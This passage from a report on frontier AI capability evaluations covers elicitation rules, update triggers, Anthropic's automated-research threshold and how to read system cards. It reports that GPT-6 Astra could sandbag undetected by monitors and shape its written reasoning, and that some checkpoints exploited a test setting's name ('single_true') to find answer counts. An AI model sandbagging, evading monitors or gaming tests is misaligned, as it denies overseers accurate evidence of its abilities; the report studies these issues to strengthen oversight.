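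AISI's examples of elicitation techniques are prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise each other. These all leave the weights unchanged, so a test that used only them would give little evidence of what an attacker who had stolen the model could do with it. AISI also hopes to use elicitation for forecasting, since what a model can do today after extensive elicitation may resemble what its successor will do easily.

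The protocol governs how AISI runs experiments. It sets no capability threshold or margin, and leaves others to decide what a score means for a release.

### The European code and the state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further than any of the three company policies. Its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. It mentions test-time computation, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as possible methods. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario, and test the model with the kind of scaffold and tools it will have once deployed.

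The Code also calls for safety margins that allow for under-elicitation, but does not specify how large they should be. If a relevant attacker could fine-tune the model, a signatory's evaluators must match that fine-tuning. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on this chapter of the Code. It is written for a hypothetical developer, as a template that companies can use as a starting point for their own rules.

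A state-of-the-art standard is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and the best scaffold for a task may be only a few weeks old, or the best elicitation for dangerous tasks may be secret. But the standard changes as elicitation methods improve, whereas Anthropic's 1% rule did not.

The American state laws barely address elicitation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. It does not specify how hard they must try to elicit a capability. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on published frameworks, so they affect elicitation mainly through what each developer chooses to write. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check a promise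 to fine-tune every model much more easily than a promise to use appropriate methods.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Some companies also address their legal obligations in a document separate from their better-known safety policy. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the legal requirements in May 2026. A reader who wants to know what a company must do, rather than what it intends to do, has to read these documents as well as the safety policies.

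### How an untested version could reach users

All three companies once tied testing to fixed amounts of progress. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google's first framework aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The companies have since replaced these numbers with judgements about whether a model has changed enough to matter.

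Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a newly released model if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must analyse a model used only inside the company within 30 days of finding that the model's risks significantly exceed those already covered. The policy sets no deadline for making that finding.

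If a rule compares each version only with the one before, a series of small updates can add up to a large gain without requiring a new analysis. For example, five updates that each add 4 points to a hacking score add 20 points in total, but no single update might be large enough to trigger the rule. Anthropic's wording avoids this in principle, because it compares new versions with models the company has analysed. But if Anthropic published a brief analysis with each update, the baseline would rise each time.

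OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, and significant changes to how it offers an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. The framework covers smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate large ones) only if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount. Someone has to notice such a rise before the framework applies to them, probably with the tests that take few resources to run.

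Rijo reports that Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. The September 2025 edition still called for a new assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. That condition is essential because later training can greatly change what a model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot described as K3 with much more post-training, solved far more hacking tasks than K3. If both came from one foundational run, they would be the same model under Google's definition.

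The European code also lets signatories assess a model less thoroughly if it closely resembles one they have fully assessed and scores no higher on light benchmarks. But they must update their report when further training, new tools or more computation per task undermines its conclusions, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. Including tools and computation is a strength, because they can improve what users get from a model without changing its weights.

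All these triggers share a flaw. To decide that an update is small enough to skip a full test, a company must estimate its capability, and the quick test behind that estimate will usually use inherited prompts. In the earlier example of a technique that helped one version and harmed the next, the inherited prompt made a 20-point improvement look like a 2-point one. A company that followed its policy exactly could see those 2 points, classify the update as minor and release it with the old safeguards. Also running the quick test with a plain prompt and the provider's current features would take little extra work, but none of the three companies' triggers clearly requires it.

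### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a capability it had not yet measured. Under its policy, the automated-research threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, it would probably bring even greater acceleration.

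Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth in effective compute. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". In a report dated one day earlier, the company did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

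One reason for a company to take precautions when it expects faster progress is that waiting for a clear measurement will tend to make them late. By the time a benchmark shows the faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic had also acknowledged, eight days earlier, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

The earlier measurements were also too close to the threshold to show whether it had been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. In the policy's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between growing 76-fold and 81-fold in a year, and no one can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*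 (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

A false alarm would also waste fairly little effort, because most of the policy's planned response would be worth having even if the acceleration came a year later than expected. The response includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and internal testers who are better at finding ways past the safeguards than the participants in its bug-bounty programmes.

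The main objection is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw far more than the public did, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders can at least ask for the tasks and transcripts behind a measurement, but an unpublished forecast gives them nothing to rerun and no date by which it could be proved wrong.

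An expectation may also be too vague to trigger the duties attached to the threshold. Anthropic guarantees outside review for reports on "highly capable" models, defined as those it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold through its expectations but Mythos 5.2 has not, it is unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable" in this sense. In the November filing, Anthropic also dropped its earlier statement that it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. It said that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow.

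The objections justify demanding more disclosure, but not waiting for a measurement. A test score is a lower bound on capability, and the evaluator's margin for later improvement is already a forecast, so a decision based only on observed capability would in effect assume that nothing will improve. But a company should not clear a model because it expects the model to be safe or the next safeguard to work, since the forecast would then replace the evidence required for a rule-out claim. Anthropic could make its own decision easier to judge by publishing the acceleration it expects and the date by which it expects to observe it.

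## Judging a published evaluation

Most people who have to judge a rule-out claim cannot rerun the tests behind it. Legislators, journalists and customers usually have only a research paper or the system card that comes with a new model. They can still judge how far the evidence supports the conclusion by checking which details of the test the document includes.

### Ten facts to look for

| Fact | A useful answer | What a missing answer can hide |
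|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A dated snapshot, and whether users get the same one | A score from an earlier checkpoint |
| Reasoning setting | The effort level, and whether the model kept its reasoning between steps | A test with reasoning switched off or discarded |
| Prompts | The full text, and how much tuning they had on this version | An inherited prompt that suits only the old version |
| Scaffold | The tools, the step limit and the handling of long histories | A broken tool or lost notes |
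| Token budget | The limit, and the share of failed runs that reached it | Runs that stopped just before succeeding |
| Attempts | The number per task, and how the scorer combined them | An ability that appears once in twenty tries |
| Fine-tuning | The data, method and amount, or a statement that there was none | What someone with the weights could add |
| Refusals | Their share, and how the scorer counted them | Caution that looks like inability |
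| Sandbagging checks | The methods, and whether they caught a planted case | Deliberate failure |
| Flattening | The score at each stage of elicitation and each budget | A curve that was still rising |

It's best to start from the document's conclusion and find the tests that support it, because many results in a system card have no bearing on any threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this easier by listing the tests used to assess each capability level separately from "additional informational assessments".

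The ten facts matter most when the model failed. If a model broke into a network and the success was genuine, the result is hardly weaker because the report omits the token limit. The most serious omission depends on the access an attacker would have. Fine-tuning matters most if outsiders may get the weights, while the number of attempts and the token limit matter more if they can reach the model only through a website.

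Several small weaknesses in a test's settings can combine into a large underestimate. In *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers mentioned earlier, Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a test with nine settings, each bringing out 95% of what the best choice would. If the losses multiply, the test brings out 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it brings out 39%. They warn that this is a simplification, because real settings interact and a good one can make up for a bad one.

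A test may have been done well even if its report omits a fact. For example, the evaluators may have retuned every prompt and not mentioned it. But until they report doing so, readers can conclude only that the model failed under the settings they disclosed.

### What research papers report

Gringras and Salahshoor first posted their audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work published since 2022 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and it selected 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

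To measure how outdated the tested models were, they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0. For each paper, they calculated how far the best model it tested scored below the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between those two Claude models, and it is growing by about four points a year.

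Only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text state when the tests took place. For the others, the audit estimates the date, and an estimate that is a few months late compares the paper with models the researchers could not have used. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between the two figures. The 3.52-point gap is the safer one to quote for how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests.

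The results on disclosure don't depend on those estimates. Of the 524 full texts on reasoning models, 111 (21.2%) report whether reasoning was on or off. Only 2.2% of abstracts do. That setting alone can determine whether a model appears capable on some tasks, so most of these papers omit information readers need to interpret the score. Yet about half of all the abstracts, by Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate, draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

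None of this shows that the papers are wrong. A paper that finds GPT-4o mini bad at diagnosis may be right about that model, and a newer model might fail too. The analysis did not rerun any of the tests, so it can't show how many conclusions would change. The error is to cite an old result as evidence of what current models can't do.

They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core is seven fields that describe the test configuration:

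- the model snapshot
- the date of the evaluation
- the reasoning mode
- access to tools
- the scaffold
- the prompting strategy
- the sampling parameters, such as temperature

*Frontier Lag* proposes its seven fields as a small addition to the guidelines that journals already use for medical and other research. They could improve the literature considerably, because authors tend to report what is easy to report. The paper cites a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 97% gave the model version but only 49% gave the exact prompt. A claim that rules out a dangerous capability needs more than the seven fields. A medical paper can describe an ordinary user's experience without fine-tuning the model or looking for sandbagging, but a company ruling out a dangerous capability has to consider someone who is trying to get the most out of the model.

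### GPT-6 Astra's system card

The best-supported conclusion in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is that the model had reached the Critical threshold in hacking, because genuine successes are enough to establish it. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to contribute ideas. They used the company's standard Codex scaffold at its "Ultra" reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (further instances of the model that work on parts of the task). Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

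OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked because some systems may not have been fixed yet. Outsiders can't confirm the result for now, but leaving out these details could hardly make the model look weaker than it is.

The same card shows how much a verdict can depend on the tester. Irregular, which ran its own tests in sandboxes without public internet access, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven Elite challenges. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests differed in web access and probably in the amount of computation, and the targets may have differed in difficulty. Someone who had only Irregular's results might reasonably have doubted that Astra met the threshold. Seven challenges are also a very small sample, and by the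 zero-success calculation, failing all of them is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

The biology results show why a report should list refusals separately. OpenAI gives each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal or evasive "safe completion" counted as a success. The middle column below is calculated from those two figures and excludes the refused questions.

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
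|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% | 54% |

How refusals are counted changes the verdict only on the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. Its 60 questions produced the equivalent of 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. The resulting score of 63.3% is well below the experts' 80%, but the model was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. On ProtocolQA, refusals can't explain the low score, because counting them all as successes still leaves it below the threshold, but a bad prompt or a low token limit could.

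Evaluators can also use similar terms for different scoring rules. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, excludes refused questions from its "refusal-corrected" scores, while OpenAI counts them as successes in its "refusal-adjusted" scores. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two rules would produce scores about four points apart. SecureBio also took its scores on the main knowledge tests from a pre-release checkpoint rather than the helpful-only version.

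OpenAI considers the Critical level in biology not yet reached. Its four current tests for that level use unpublished laboratory data or predictions about how viruses and proteins behave, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. It came closest on predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes the tools it supplied and reports helpful-only results for the other three tests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the shortfall on those three. The evidence supports the claim that Astra does not reach the thresholds with those tools. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do for an expert team able to fine-tune it, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary.

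One of the older biology tests would have badly misled anyone who looked only at the score. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the prompt didn't say how many to expect. Picking one at random would be right 20% of the time, yet both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra probably named several candidates or none, so its zero, though far below the 30% threshold, may mostly reflect the missing information rather than inability. OpenAI noticed that some interim checkpoints had found the number of correct answers in a setting whose name contained "single_true", and it is retiring the test.

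In the AI research test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for "High". Allowing for sampling error alone, the true solve rate could be as high as about 89%. The result therefore supports OpenAI's claim only if the threshold is far enough above 89% to allow for better elicitation. The text that reports the score does not give the threshold as a number.

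OpenAI also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without the monitors catching it, and that it controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI stresses that this came from adversarial tests and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. Still, the common practice of checking transcripts for sandbagging is less reliable for Astra than it was for earlier models. A check that doesn't rely on the written reasoning, such as fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, gives stronger evidence.

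Readers also need to check which configuration produced a number and which edition of the card it comes from. Before the launch, OpenAI noted that its published hacking results for Astra came from a special access programme, not the default product. That is the right choice for estimating the model's maximum capability, but the scores don't describe what an ordinary customer gets. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the evaluation with a wrong setting.

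### Cards from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a short assessment by METR of the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

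That is good disclosure, and it shows that the judgement is mostly an expert reading of Anthropic's own measurements. If Anthropic had tested the model with a poor scaffold, 212 benchmark scores could all be too low, and METR's few tests might not reveal it. The assessment can support an informed opinion about Mythos 5.1, but it can't independently establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

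METR (2026) had acknowledged this limit in June, when it reported that 38 of its hardest software tasks could not set an upper bound on the abilities of the earlier Claude Mythos 5. It still judged that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on mistakes it had seen, such as pursuing poorly chosen measures of success, and partly on limited further evidence from Anthropic that progress was on trend. Anyone who quotes the judgement should also mention that the tasks did not set an upper bound.

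The model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research as "CCL not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. This label is a rule-out claim that includes none of the ten facts, so anyone who wants to assess it has to turn to Google's longer safety and security report. It also doesn't show how close the model came to either level. FutureSearch considers Google well short of its alert thresholds for AI research but gives a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

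### What outside access adds

Key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Access helps the public only if the evaluators see the right things and can report enough of them for others to judge.

Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show that a review without redactions doesn't necessarily tell readers more than a redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. For the section on automated research, METR had far deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most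 informative. The first review had no redactions because the reviewers had seen less secret material.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the deeper assessment for eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. It saw metrics on how Anthropic trains its models, figures for how much computation the training takes, and benchmark scores for internal models.

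This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version added that it "seems plausible" the company had exceeded two overall, although Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. The size of the acceleration had become harder to settle by testing alone because, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated.

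METR concluded that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and that criticism is fair. The public sentence was accurate for the central estimate, but it left out that the uncertainty extended across the company's warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk was low, so the dispute was about how close the company was to that threshold.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or its earlier scores may have been too low. If weak elicitation made those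 earlier scores too low, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing.

Unreleased models also made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. An outsider could not have learned this even from every published system card. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR saw no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration but cannot check its reasoning.

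Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The strongest reason to withhold details of an evaluation is that someone could misuse them. Anyone could misuse an attack on an unrepaired browser, and OpenAI treats its detailed scenarios for biological attacks as similarly dangerous. It shared those scenarios with selected third parties, who could give feedback without spreading them. For software flaws, a company can publish the details once the maintainers have released a repair. Most of the ten facts raise neither concern. Knowing a token limit, a number of attempts or a refusal rate would barely help an attacker, though a scaffold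 or a set of fine-tuning data might.

METR quotes Anthropic as wanting to redact "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster rivals could make the risk worse, so this concern is not only commercial. But the redactions also prevent readers from checking a claim that matters to them, and Anthropic benefits commercially whatever its motive.

METR deals with redactions by stating what they affected. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a much more reassuring statement that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text noted otherwise.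 Such statements reveal no secrets and should accompany every outside review. Readers still have to trust METR, which depends on the companies for access.

A company can also give written assurances about facts it won't publish, as OpenAI did when it answered METR's checklist about GPT-5. If voluntary disclosure isn't enough, a legislature can demand more. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Elected officials would then see the evidence, and competitors wouldn't if Congress kept it confidential.

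Cost is a better excuse for academics than for companies. A small research group may not be able to afford the best model at its highest reasoning setting. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders provide access to models and make grants conditional on disclosure, and that journal editors and reviewers enforce the checklist. For a company, most of the ten facts are already in the test logs, so publishing them takes little work. Fine-tuning, checking for sandbagging and running until the gains flatten can be expensive, but a company that skipped them can report that at no extra expense.
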